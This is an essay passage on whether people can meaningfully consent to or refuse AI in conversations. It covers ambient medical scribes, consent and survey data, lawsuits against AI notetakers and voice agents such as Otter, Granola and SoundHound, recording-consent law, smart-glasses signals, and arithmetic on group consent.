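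Some patients never get the chance to refuse, because the doctor guesses that they would. Clinicians told Lawrence and colleagues that they had a "gut feeling" for who wouldn't like the scribe. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area and observed five of them at work. One said of very sensitive appointments where a scribe would be used for the first time, "I usually just don't bring it up". Huang and colleagues treat these as visits without a scribe, so the doctors weren't recording in secret. Not asking is considerate, but it leaves the patients most likely to refuse out of consent rates.

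*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* describes a much smaller palliative care pilot with a clear denominator. Two trainee doctors set out to use a scribe 22 times, gave up once for hygiene reasons, and got consent the other 21 times. If one in five patients would refuse, 21 agreements in a row would happen less than 1% of the time, but with a refusal rate of 13%, they would happen about one time in 20. So the pilot can't confirm Kaiser Permanente's figure, but it suggests that refusals in person are fairly rare, provided the trainees didn't pick patients they expected to agree.

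### About one patient in five would rather not

Patients express more reluctance in surveys, where they don't have to say no to a doctor. Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, emailed a survey to patients of the University of California, Davis, before its clinics introduced scribes. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026), in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, gave questionnaires to people in a British fracture clinic's waiting room. Lawrence and colleagues surveyed patients of NYU Langone, a New York health system, who had already had a visit with a scribe.

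The most useful sample comes from *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, for which Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,202 patients at Stanford after visits in which the clinician had used a scribe. Clinicians had to tell everyone in the room before recording, and patients could decline.

| Study | Who answered | Reluctant answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiserowitz and colleagues | 1,893 patients, before rollout | Expected a negative effect on the visit | 19% |
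| Kathiramalai and colleagues | 54 patients in a waiting room | Unlikely to opt in | 24% |
| Lawrence and colleagues, short explanation | 103 patients who had experienced a scribe | Did not agree | 18% |
| Shah and colleagues | 2,202 patients, after a visit with a scribe | Would not like it next time | 19% |
| Kaiser Permanente | 118 patients, after a visit with a scribe | Some discomfort | 8% |

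The five figures come from asking different people different questions, and none of the samples represents patients in general. At UC Davis, only about 20% of those invited completed the survey, and most respondents were over 50. Still, four of the five figures fall between 18% and 24%, and the lowest is at least 16 times the reported refusal rate.

The Stanford result matters most because the survey included only patients who had just had a visit with the scribe running, and 416 of them didn't want it again. Some may have changed their minds after seeing it work or reading a clumsy note. Others may have gone along with it without ever wanting it. Shah and colleagues didn't ask why, and they don't know how many people received the survey, so unhappy patients could be over- or underrepresented.

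Someone can also mildly prefer a visit without the scribe and still be content to let the doctor use it, much as people let a friend choose the restaurant. Agreeing for that reason is still meaningful consent. So the gap between the preferences people report in surveys and how often they refuse is a reason to ask why they agree, but it isn't enough to answer that question.

### An attentive doctor, or a question that is hard to answer no

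Perhaps patients agree because they want a doctor who looks at them, and think the risk is small. Of the 39 patients surveyed in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, 27 said their doctor focused on them more. In the Kaiser Permanente survey, 47% thought their doctor had spent less time looking at the screen. When the UC Davis patients wrote down what they hoped for, the most common theme was better human contact, which appeared in 42% of the comments. At Stanford, 70% found the scribe helpful. These patients get a benefit they can see, which most cookie banners don't offer.

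The other possibility is that patients agree because the request tells them very little and is awkward to refuse. Lawrence and colleagues tested the first part of this explanation. They recruited their 103 patients through Dscout, a research app, and paid each $30 for an hour-long survey. The patients read two sample requests for consent. One gave basic information about the scribe, and 84 agreed (81.6%). The other added details about the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved, and 57 agreed (55.3%), about a third fewer.

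The same people answered both versions instead of being randomly assigned to one, so the longer version may have suggested that there was something to worry about. It also added all three kinds of detail at once, so we can't tell which of them put people off. Company involvement is a plausible reason, since 61 of the 103 people didn't want their data shared with the vendor. People also answered without a doctor waiting for their reply. The sample was young for a group of patients, with an average age of 37, and four in five had finished college.

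Even so, a net loss of 27 people out of 103 is too large to attribute to chance. The extra details also mattered to the patients, at least 96% of whom rated how the audio is used, where it goes and who has access to it as important to their decision. But more than half still agreed when given the details, and their consent looks solid.

Later work has tended to cite only the higher consent rate. Leiserowitz and colleagues report that 81.6% of patients in Lawrence and colleagues' study consented when they had basic information, and take this as support for their own conclusion that most patients will accept a scribe after "appropriate education". They leave out that agreement fell when patients learned more. Learning how a scribe frees the doctor from typing may well make patients keener, but learning where the recording goes seems to make them less willing.

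Doctors often can't supply the second kind. One doctor Huang and colleagues interviewed, who worked at a rural walk-in clinic, recalled questions about data storage and access that they didn't feel able to answer fully. Some of the doctors had training materials from their clinic, but most had tried out products themselves and knew varying amounts about how they worked. The interviews took place in autumn 2024, when 12 of the 17 doctors had used a scribe for less than six months, so doctors may be better prepared now. Many of the New York clinicians were also unsure about data storage, even though their own institution was piloting the tool.

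Patients can find it awkward to refuse. One New York doctor asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" A patient suggested that the front desk ask instead, so that nobody feels pressured. Another patient wanted to know whether opting out was possible at all or whether this was how the office would work from now on. Asking can be awkward for doctors too, because it can arouse suspicion. One doctor's patients responded, "Why do you have to ask me about this?"

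Of 54 patients at the British clinic, 29 said a recommendation from their clinician would make no difference to whether they agreed, and six said it would make them less likely to agree. The other 19, quite a large share, admitted it would make them more likely to agree. But people are poor judges of how they will behave under mild social pressure, and these patients were predicting it from the waiting room.

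A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. A health system would randomly vary who asks (the doctor in the room, or a message to the patient a few days earlier) and how much the request explains. It would log an outcome for every eligible visit, including those where the doctor chose not to mention the scribe, and afterwards ask all the patients privately what they had wanted. If agreement stays near 99% for a detailed request answered at home, patients do want the scribe. If it falls only when the request includes more detail, the usual request explains too little. If it falls when patients answer at home, the doctor's presence accounted for some of the agreement. The message would need a required yes or no, because otherwise unopened messages would look like refusals.

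Until somebody runs this, the best guess is that both explanations are right about different patients. Most people like the scribe, and many would still agree if they knew more. Perhaps a fifth would rather not have it but mostly don't say so in the room. Another group, possibly as large as a quarter, agrees to the short request but would refuse the full one. The estimate of a quarter depends on a single study of 103 people, so it could easily be far off.

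### Consent that changes during the visit

A patient who agrees to an AI scribe at the start of a visit doesn't yet know what she will talk about. One Toronto doctor told Huang and colleagues about a patient who agreed to the scribe and later, in a vulnerable moment, asked for it to be turned off. Another patient refused to have a sensitive matter recorded, even though the doctor promised to delete the recording. "He just wanted me to do it," the doctor said.

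The promise of deletion addressed the processing, but this patient still objected to the scribe's presence. Most of the trouble in Leonardo Borges's group chats involved friends who accepted the agent's presence but knew little about the processing. A good request has to cover both presence and processing, and a person may change her mind about only one of them.

Most patients who grow uneasy probably don't ask the doctor to stop, since they can just say less. In Lawrence and colleagues' survey, 63% expected to behave no differently at a routine physical examination with a scribe running. But 35% said they would be more likely to censor themselves when discussing mental health, 41% when discussing sexual health and 52% when discussing illegal activity. Consent records wouldn't show this kind of refusal, and it may harm the patient more than an open refusal would, because the doctor treats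 her without knowing something that matters.

Huang and colleagues conclude that consent to an AI scribe is better understood as an "ongoing negotiation" than as a single agreement. They suggest visible pause buttons and a clear sign that the device is recording. Lawrence and colleagues propose two steps, in which patients receive information before the visit and confirm their consent in the room. They also propose a partial opt-in, which would let someone accept the scribe for a check-up but exclude it from a mental health assessment. They want this consent to be separate from the general form that patients sign to receive treatment.

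Both proposals fit what patients say they want. At the British fracture clinic, 24 of 54 wanted to give consent every time the AI is used and another 12 at every visit, while only six were happy to agree once for all future visits. The remaining 12 preferred no AI at all. But 13 people said in answer to a separate question that they would rather not be told about the AI, so repeated requests would also annoy some patients.

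Short appointments leave little time to ask for consent. The doctor at the rural walk-in clinic estimated that explaining the scribe to a new patient took two to five minutes of a 10-to-15-minute appointment. Sending information in advance would help, and 43% of the UC Davis patients wanted to hear about the scribe when they made the appointment. But as one of the New York doctors pointed out, patients can click through a portal message without reading it.

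Meaningful consent is harder still to get on hospital wards. Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, interviewed ten junior doctors in Ireland after simulated ward rounds with an AI scribe. One doctor raised the problem that some patients lack the capacity to consent, for example because of dementia or acute confusion. These patients don't meet Solove's third condition for meaningful consent, and a longer explanation or a pause button won't change that. Another doctor thought it would be awkward to carry a listening device from bed to bed if only some patients had agreed.

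### Meetings

Much less evidence comes from outside medicine. The closest counterpart is the *AutoMeet* survey, which promised to delete the recording. In effect, *AutoMeet* gave people the reassuring facts about processing, whereas Lawrence and colleagues' longer request gave patients the unsettling ones. Asking the same 41 people both versions would have been informative.

No one could calculate a refusal rate for an agent that follows the *Jarvis* rule, because people who object strongly enough stay away and can't be told apart from other absentees. *Jarvis* also raises a social problem that scribes don't, because the agent can correct a participant in front of the group. Its designers recognise this as separate from any concern about data. Their remedy is to let the group decide whether the agent may speak, so the person about to be corrected has to rely on everyone else's judgement.

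## Can people who did not choose the AI refuse it?

Most patients whose doctor uses an ambient scribe are at least asked about it. Justin Brewer alleges that nobody asked him when he joined a Zoom meeting on 24 February 2025 in which another participant was using Otter Notetaker, a bot that transcribes meetings. Brewer had no Otter account. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), the class action he filed that August, he alleges that he had no reason to suspect that Otter itself, as opposed to the participant using the bot, would keep his words and train its AI on them.

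Brewer was not an Otter user, so someone else switched the AI on, held the account and controlled the settings. According to his complaint, the bot asks the host for permission if the host isn't an Otter customer, but it asks nobody else, and only the host can turn it off. Otter emails participants a warning before the meeting only if the account holder turns that option on. Otter tells account holders in its privacy policy to get the "necessary permissions" from co-workers and friends, so the person responsible for asking is a customer who wants the notes and may never have read the policy.

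Brewer could have refused by asking the host to remove the bot in front of everyone, or by leaving. Both are harder when the host is also the boss. Someone who phones a restaurant and reaches a voice agent can hang up, but then goes without the order. In private life, people may not get the chance to refuse, because nobody mentions the AI. The Next Web's *People are quietly recording every conversation they have with AI* relays interviews from the *Wall Street Journal* in which a startup founder said she records first dates and sends the transcripts to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for feedback. Others had recorded therapy sessions, doctor's appointments and dinners with friends without telling the other person. So even a doctor who always asks before using her own scribe may be recorded by a patient who doesn't ask her.

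Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were built for one person but also involve other people. They trace many of the problems to what they call the single-user assumption. The usual chat format labels all human input as coming from one "user", and the memory, permissions and preferences belong to that person too. When the assistant receives somebody else's words, perhaps through a microphone in a shared room, it may treat them as its owner's instructions. It may also reveal the owner's stored information to other people, or draw sensitive conclusions about someone who has never used it. Chen and colleagues found that designers have responded to some of these risks much more than to others. They included only studies that gave evidence or reasoning for a risk, so the review can't show how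 often these problems occur.

### Whose permission the law requires

In the United States, federal law and most states, including Texas and New York, allow a conversation to be recorded if one participant agrees, a rule called one-party consent. Some states require all-party consent, meaning everyone has to agree. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026) lists nine all-party states: California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington. The Next Web counts eleven. Such lists differ partly because some states have one rule for phone calls and another for face-to-face conversations.

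Where the one-party rule applies, the host's agreement makes the recording lawful. A colleague can object, but her objection has no legal effect, so she depends on the host's willingness to stop. On a video call with people in several states, it may be unclear which rule applies. Many states apply the law of the place where the recording is made, but California has applied its all-party rule to recordings made elsewhere that put Californians at a disadvantage.

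California's rule comes from the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which the state adopted in 1967 because legislators feared that new eavesdropping devices threatened private conversation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), it also lets people sue if a violation injures them. Three of its sections matter for AI in conversations:

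- Section 631 prohibits intercepting a communication in transit without authorisation.
- Section 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on a confidential communication unless everyone consents.
- Section 632.7 prohibits recording certain calls on mobile and cordless phones unless everyone consents.

Section 631 is aimed at outsiders, because a participant in a conversation can't wiretap it. Many of the AI cases therefore depend on whether the AI company counts as an outsider. According to Bloomberg Government, some courts treat the company as the user's tool, much like a tape recorder. Others treat it as an eavesdropper if it can use the conversation for its own purposes, even if it never does.

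A federal court in California took the second view in a case about restaurant phone lines. The plaintiff, Eliza Taylor, had given her order and payment details to an AI agent that ConverseNow ran on a Domino's line. According to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025), the court refused to treat ConverseNow as a mere extension of Domino's. Taylor had pointed to ConverseNow's statements that its system learned from "processing millions of live conversations each month".

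Plaintiffs have a harder case under the federal Wiretap Act, because it requires only one party's consent and the host agreed to the AI. They try to get around this with the crime-or-tort exception, under which one party's consent doesn't count if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invading someone's privacy). Plaintiffs argue that the AI company captured the conversation in order to use it in ways that break other laws, such as CIPA, so the host's consent can't protect the company.

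Courts have been wary of this argument, with good reason. If the recording itself could count as the separate wrong, the exception would turn the federal one-party rule into an all-party rule wherever state law is stricter. In March 2026, two courts ruled in cases about hospitals whose websites sent visitors' health information to other companies. According to Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026), the first court held that the exception applies only if someone intercepted the communication specifically to commit a separate wrong. The second court applied a similarly strict test. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that another court dismissed a suit, based only on federal law, over AI-transcribed dental calls.

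### Four lawsuits

Four suits in California courts show the different ways an AI can pick up what users and non-users say. Most of the details below are allegations. Courts have ruled on whether two of the suits can go ahead, which depends on whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their claims were true.

#### Otter: a bot that everyone can see

By August 2026 Brewer's suit had merged with three others, and Otter had asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that it only provides a service to the host. On 13 August Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main claims to continue under the federal Wiretap Act, CIPA and an Illinois law on biometric data such as voiceprints. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she found it plausible that recording, transcribing and retaining private conversations without consent had caused injury. She dismissed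 the computer hacking claims and several narrower ones, but let the plaintiffs amend.

Judge Lee's reasoning on section 631 depended on what Otter allegedly does with conversations. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own models and services. This allowed them to argue that Otter was an eavesdropper rather than the host's assistant.

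A rival company that transcribes a meeting, hands over the transcript and gives up any right to use it would presumably have a better defence, although the other participants would have had no more chance to refuse. In California, those participants might still have a claim under section 632 against the person who switched on the transcription. But that person is likely to be a colleague or client, whom few people want to sue over a transcript.

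O'Connell reports in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that Judge Lee found the crime-or-tort theory plausible, so the federal claim survived despite the host's consent. He also reports that a separate invasion-of-privacy claim survived only for a plaintiff who had been talking to a medical provider. Plaintiffs who merely called their conversations "sensitive" lost that claim, so an ordinary work meeting may not be private enough for it. O'Connell runs a consultancy for wealth managers and isn't a neutral legal authority, but his account fits the others.

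In a March 2026 filing summarised in MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US privacy claims against Otter.ai* (2026), the plaintiffs also allege that Otter recorded job interviews, medical consultations and other confidential discussions even after participants tried to disable the notetaker. If this is true, objecting to the bot did not always stop it from recording.

#### Granola: a notetaker that nobody else can see

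Tarra Chamberlain, who lives in Florida, sued Granola on 30 July 2026, alleging that it intercepted and recorded a virtual meeting without her knowledge. PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models* reports that she wants to represent people across the United States, with a separate group for California. She alleges that Granola markets the absence of a visible bot as an advantage. Her central argument is that the other participants can't have consented to the notetaker if they don't know about it.

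Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, note that Chamberlain concedes that Granola offers ways to notify people but objects that the customer has to turn them on. She also alleges that on some plans Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. A participant without an account has no opt-out setting.

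The complaint contrasts Granola with notetakers that visibly join a meeting, announce themselves or let participants remove them, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI Meeting Tools Face Wiretapping Wake-Up Call* (2026). Otter's bot, which is the subject of its own lawsuit, is a more respectful design in one sense, since Brewer could at least have seen a bot in the meeting.

#### SoundHound: a recording notice that left something out

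In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, the plaintiff says she phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound. She alleges that it transcribed the call as she spoke, collected her name and credit-card details, and kept the information to improve SoundHound's AI. She heard a notice that the call "will be recorded", but argues that this didn't tell her another company was receiving the call and using it for its own purposes.

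Many people would stay on the line after hearing that familiar sentence. Some would feel differently if it named an AI company and mentioned training, as some patients in the New York scribe study did when they read the longer request. But even with a complete notice, Thompson could only have accepted SoundHound or hung up.

Thompson uses SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence, quoting its statements that the company uses conversational data to improve its services and shares some information with partners. Taylor used ConverseNow's policy in much the same way. Companies could respond by no longer using the data, or by writing vaguer policies, which would leave non-users knowing even less.

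Bleicher and Landis think Thompson probably left out federal claims to keep her case in state court, where it can be easier to show she has the right to sue. Their 22 October 2026 account of the complaints in *Thompson* and *Chamberlain* reports no ruling in either case.

#### Google: an AI that was already in the mailbox

In *Thele v. Google*, the plaintiffs allege that Google turned on features powered by Gemini, its AI model, by default in Gmail, Google Chat and Google Meet. They allege that this gave the AI access to private communications without their knowledge or consent.

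In July 2026 the court dismissed the Google case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, which in federal court requires a concrete harm. They had alleged that Gemini could access sensitive information, but they hadn't identified anything personal that it did access or explained how this harmed them. The plaintiffs in the Otter case, by contrast, alleged actual recordings. The court also said the Google plaintiffs couldn't seek an order to stop the practice, since they could switch the features off themselves. They have since filed an amended complaint, according to Bleicher and Landis.

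The second part of the *Thele* ruling depends on the plaintiffs having had accounts and settings. Someone who emails a Gmail user from another provider, or joins a Google Meet call as a guest, can't switch anything off. If a non-user sued over the same features, Google couldn't argue that she could have turned them off, but she would still have to show what Gemini had read and how it harmed her.

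### What a lawsuit can do for a non-user

Lawsuits come too late to work as a refusal, and only people who find out about the AI can sue. The main value of lawsuits is probably the pressure they put on companies. O'Connell puts damages at up to $5,000 per violation under CIPA, and at the greater of $10,000 or $100 a day under the federal act. In a class action with thousands of members, damages could cost a company more than redesigning the product, and a redesign would also help people who never sue.

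In August 2026, California legislators unanimously passed a bill to narrow CIPA and sent it to the governor. It would end private suits that treat ordinary website tracking as illegal surveillance of phone lines. According to Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026), the bill would leave sections 631 and 632, the two that matter most here, unchanged.

European law gives non-users more protection. The GDPR protects the person the data is about, whether or not she has an account. If a company records her on the basis of its "legitimate interests" rather than her consent, she has a right to object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh her interests. EU law also requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, but that duty doesn't include giving them a way to refuse it.

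The GDPR doesn't cover someone who records purely for private or household purposes, such as a friend at dinner, but it does cover the company that supplies the app. The non-user can therefore object to the company but may have no claim under the GDPR against the friend. To object, she has to know that a recording exists and which company has it, which Chamberlain says she didn't know.

### Can people tell that the AI is there?

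Designers have tried several ways to make an AI's presence obvious to people who didn't choose it. *Jarvis* goes further than most by appearing in the participant list and raising its hand. In live Zoom sessions with 23 people, participants said they preferred this version to one that speaks directly. They had all volunteered to try the agent, so their preference doesn't show how a reluctant colleague would feel.

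The software transcribes every remark except noises of agreement such as "yeah", along with the speaker's identity and the time, whether or not the group lets the agent speak. It then sorts each remark into one of six categories, including "incorrect fact" and "off topic". A participant who never lets the agent speak still has her statements checked against the shared document.

*Jarvis* uses models small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers, which could matter more to non-users than the raised hand. The conversation needn't reach an AI company, and most of the complaints against Otter and SoundHound are about what the company does with people's words. But if an employer hosts the system, that employer may be the one an employee least wants to have a transcript.

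A stop button that any participant can press would do more for someone who wants to refuse, because they wouldn't have to persuade the host. Brewer's complaint cites Read.ai, a competitor of Otter, as better practice because it lets any participant stop the recording, with or without an account. Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* notes that products differ, and that some give control only to the host or the subscriber. But a shared button also lets one person take the notes away from a colleague who needs them. Bloomberg Government notes that AI notes can make meetings more accessible to people with different abilities or people who speak another language.

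#### Messages and watermarks

Any Granola customer can now switch on two signals that show other people on a video call that it is being transcribed. One posts a message in the meeting chat when transcription starts. The other keeps a watermark on the customer's video until transcription ends, so people who join late can see it too. Companies on Granola's Enterprise plan can require both signals for all their staff. They work on Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams, but in a face-to-face meeting or a phone call the customer has to tell people.

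Granola acknowledges in its own guide to meeting consent that these signals "give notice, not agreement." The company also recommends telling people out loud, because they may miss a notification, and advises customers to stop the software and take notes by hand if anyone declines. A customer who did all this would be treating non-users quite well.

But the scripts in Granola's guide don't meet its own standard for informed consent, which is that people know an AI is transcribing, what it keeps, who can see the notes and how long they last. The guide offers three scripts, for sales calls, client meetings and internal meetings. None covers who can see the notes or how long they are kept, or mentions that Granola may train on anonymised data unless the customer has opted out. Only the client script includes an offer to take notes by hand. Colleagues, who may find it hardest to refuse, are only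 asked whether they are comfortable.

Granola also advises customers to ask for consent before the discussion begins and to let the transcript capture the spoken answer as proof. Transcription must already be running at that point, so it records a "no" as well as a "yes". Customers can delete that part afterwards, but a person who objects to the AI has to trust them to do so.

#### Lights on glasses

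Smart glasses make the problem more pressing, because strangers have no meeting chat to check for notice of an AI. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market research showing that shipments of smart glasses without displays rose 210% from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled again in 2025.

The standard signal to bystanders is a small light. *Wearable AI, Bystander Notice, and the Question of Privacy Frictions* (Takhshid, 2024) describes two versions. Meta's glasses have a light that comes on when the wearer takes pictures or streams live, and they won't start recording if something, such as tape, covers it. Humane's wearable AI pin had a "Trust Light" that came on whenever a sensor was active. If someone tampered with the light's chip, the pin shut down until Humane repaired it.

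Neither light helps a person who is blind or standing where she can't see it. Meta describes its light as a signal that the camera is in use, so a bystander who sees that the light is off still can't tell whether the microphone is picking up speech. Even the wearer may not know. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* covers a proposed class action by a man who alleges that his own glasses recorded several conversations although he hadn't said the words that activate them.

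There is little direct evidence on how many people notice these signals. Granola admits that people can miss its notifications but gives no figures. Takhshid's criticism of lights relies on situations in which they can't work, and she cites no experiment that counted how many bystanders saw one. Few people opened the software licences on websites, which isn't encouraging, but a sentence in a chat window is much shorter than a licence. Researchers could find out cheaply by running ordinary meetings with the watermark on and asking participants afterwards whether an AI was taking notes.

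### Takhshid's case for friction

Zahra Takhshid, a law professor at the University of Denver, thinks regulators should stop leaving this to manufacturers and require "privacy frictions" in wearable devices that record sound or video. These are noticeable steps that make recording less effortless, so that people nearby realise what is happening and have a chance to object.

Takhshid first argues that written notices fail, because they are hard for buyers to use, particularly when a device has no screen, and do nothing for a bystander who never bought it. She then rejects two ways of leaving the problem to individuals, and so turns to the design of the device. Meta asks wearers to respect people's preferences and to turn the glasses off in sensitive places such as a doctor's office or a locker room, but she doubts that such advice does much to protect bystanders. Bystanders could also defend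 themselves with make-up or glasses that defeat face recognition, but only until companies find a way round them.

She doesn't prescribe one method. The right friction depends on the device and could change as people's sense of reasonable notice changes. An early example is a 2009 bill in the US Congress that would have required phone cameras to make a shutter sound, but it didn't pass. A sound also reaches people who can't see a light.

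Takhshid limits the duty to people the device directly interacts with, such as someone the wearer is talking to or filming. This keeps the rule workable, but it leaves out people who are merely nearby, such as a couple at the next table whose conversation the microphone may pick up just as well.

The most doubtful part of Takhshid's proposal is that the law would presume consent from a bystander who has had reasonable notice and says nothing after the signal. She compares this to the contracts that come inside a product's box. American courts sometimes hold buyers to those terms if a notice on the outside mentioned them and the buyer had a fair chance to read them and return the product. She acknowledges that many scholars call this consent a fiction, and that a bystander who sees a light can't know what will later happen to the recording.

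Takhshid's presumption could leave some bystanders worse off. In a state that requires all parties to consent to recording, a person who missed the light can now argue that she never agreed, but under Takhshid's rule a court might decide that the light was enough. The notice requirement seems worth having without the presumption, especially since Takhshid wants bystanders to be able to object anyway.

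Another option is to make consent explicit. Rewind, a company that was developing a recording necklace, proposed storing only the voices of the wearer and of people who had agreed aloud, using voice fingerprints to tell them apart. Takhshid thinks this could be an effective friction, though she asks how it would handle children. But to leave someone's voice out, the device has to analyse that voice first, and the Illinois claims against Otter are about the capture of voiceprints. Rewind's other idea was to store only written summaries and no audio. Granola says it deletes its audio too, but that didn't prevent Chamberlain's lawsuit.

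#### What friction does to the wearer

Frictions might protect bystanders even if nobody notices them, because they also slow down the wearer. In the browser experiment, people accepted cookies far less often when doing so took an extra click. If wearers behave like web users, an extra step before each recording would prevent a lot of casual recording, such as when someone records a dinner only because it takes no effort.

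For people who depend on the device, the same extra step would get in the way of things they need to do. Takhshid calls friction "a potential nuisance for the device maker and the user", and she considers blind people as bystanders but never as wearers. But accessibility is one of the main uses for smart glasses in Gao and colleagues' survey. A blind man might use them dozens of times a day to read a menu or find out what is in front of him. Having to announce each use would also reveal his disability to strangers. A light or a shutter sound would burden him much less.

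Rewind's rule would be hardest on deaf people. Suppose a deaf woman wears glasses that show live captions of what people around her are saying. If the captions had to leave out anyone who hadn't agreed aloud, she would lose track of the conversation each time someone new joined in, although everyone else at the table could hear that person.

The distinction between presence and processing suggests a fairer rule. Regulators could allow live assistance with only a simple signal and set stricter requirements for storing, sharing or training on what the device picks up. A friend who talks to the woman with the captions has little to fear from text that disappears after a few seconds, but might well object to a transcript that stays on a company's servers. The friend could not check that the captions disappear, so the rule would work best for devices built without the ability to save what they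 pick up.

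## What would it take to ask everyone every time?

The most conscientious people who use AI in conversations already ask each person whose words the AI takes in, explain what will happen to those words, and switch it off when someone says no. Solove thinks that even if everyone did this, it would fail, because express consent doesn't scale. Thousands of organisations handle each person's data, often for several purposes, and the GDPR requires separate consent for each purpose. Anyone who tried to learn enough to answer every request properly would be in what he calls a "permanent privacy school". So people stop trying and give each new request less thought, and their consent means less as the law relies on it more.

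Solove discusses websites and apps, where each request goes to one person. In a conversation, the number of people matters as well as the number of requests. Rough arithmetic illustrates how fast the problem grows, but several inputs are guesses, so the results are not forecasts.

### Minutes for a click, hours for an explanation

Participants in the browser experiment spent 7.34 seconds on a neutral cookie banner and visited about 53 sites a week, which comes to 6.5 minutes a week at one banner per site. There is no good count of how many AI systems a person will talk to or near. If it were 25 a day, across meetings, phone calls, group chats and passers-by in smart glasses, answering their requests at 7.34 seconds each would take 21 minutes a week. At 10 a day, it would take about 9 minutes.

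Most people could spare 21 minutes, but 7.34 seconds is only long enough to click a button. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much longer it takes to understand something. In the study, 293 parents of young children decided whether their child could use a learning website. Each parent saw its privacy policy in one of six formats, then took a six-question quiz, needing five correct answers to pass. Those who got plain text spent a median of 10 seconds on the policy, and 17% passed. Those who also had to go through timed slides of the main terms spent a median of 70 seconds, and 42% passed. Each group had only about 50 people, and the difference between these two wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the slides probably helped, but perhaps by less than these figures suggest.

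At 70 seconds each, 25 encounters a day would take 3.4 hours a week. Adding the quiz would bring the time to 152 seconds each, or 7.4 hours a week, which is most of a working day. These totals are overestimates for someone who meets the same notetaker every morning and needs the explanation only once. But the same product can treat people's words differently depending on the customer's plan and settings, so knowing the product isn't always enough.

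Explanations can also use up the time that the AI saves. Clinicians in the Pennsylvania trial saved about two minutes of note-writing per appointment, while the doctor at the rural walk-in clinic needed two to five minutes to explain a scribe to a new patient. In meetings, the host gets the notes, but the guests spend time reading the request. If seven guests each read for 70 seconds, that takes about eight minutes in total.

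In *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, Corren (2023) argues that regulators should consider how much work consent requests create for individuals, just as they already consider how much work a new rule creates for companies.

### When one person in the room says no

If each of *n* people refuses with probability *p*, and their answers don't affect one another, the probability that everyone agrees is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The lowest rate in the table, 0.5%, is close to the refusal rate reported for ambient scribes. The highest, 20%, is roughly the share of patients who said in surveys that they would rather not have one. The 5% rate is simply a value in between.

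| Chance that each person refuses | 2 people | 8 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 96% | 90% |
| 5% | 90% | 66% | 36% |
| 20% | 64% | 17% | 1% |

Asking everyone every time works quite well, even in large meetings, if people refuse as rarely as patients reportedly do. But if everyone who privately wanted to refuse did so, an eight-person meeting would have an AI notetaker only about one time in six. So asking every time looks practical in groups partly because people who would rather refuse keep quiet.

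In real groups, people's answers do affect each other. Someone who has heard six colleagues say "fine" is less likely to object, and a guest who hears the most senior person object may join in. People in the same meeting may also share a reason to refuse, such as a confidential project or a boss they don't trust. Refusals therefore cluster, and for a given average refusal rate, clustering makes unanimous agreement more common than the formula predicts. In the extreme case where everyone in a group always gives the same answer, a 5% refusal rate would leave 95% of eight-person meetings unanimously in favour, instead of 66%. Because the same people tend to meet every week, some teams would always have the notetaker and others never would.

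A group that disagrees about using AI needs a rule for deciding. If one refusal is enough to stop the AI, the objector gets what she wants, but everyone knows she is the reason they have no AI notes, so the rule depends on her having the courage to object. An anonymous vote would make this easier, although in a meeting of three, people could often guess who refused.

Majority rule removes that pressure by making her objection almost irrelevant. If each person has a 20% chance of objecting, at least one person would object in 83% of eight-person meetings, but five or more would object in only about 1%, so the notetaker would nearly always stay on. An outvoted colleague has taken part in a group decision but has not consented, and the AI still takes in her words.

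A stricter standard of consent makes unanimity much rarer. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) argue that the law shouldn't tolerate doubtful consent, and that whoever asks for consent should produce reliable evidence that the person understood. Both also worked on the experiment with parents, which shows what this might involve. Parents who failed the quiz after the slides could review them and try again, and 26 of the 48 eventually passed. The rest weren't allowed to consent. If all eight people in a meeting had to pass, and people passed at that rate, fewer than one meeting in 100 would qualify.

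In the three formats that let parents consent whatever their quiz score, 110 parents failed the quiz and 97.3% of them consented anyway. So a test of understanding would block many agreements that companies currently count as valid, which Frischmann and Rajtmajer would presumably see as the test's purpose.

### How many objectors end up protected

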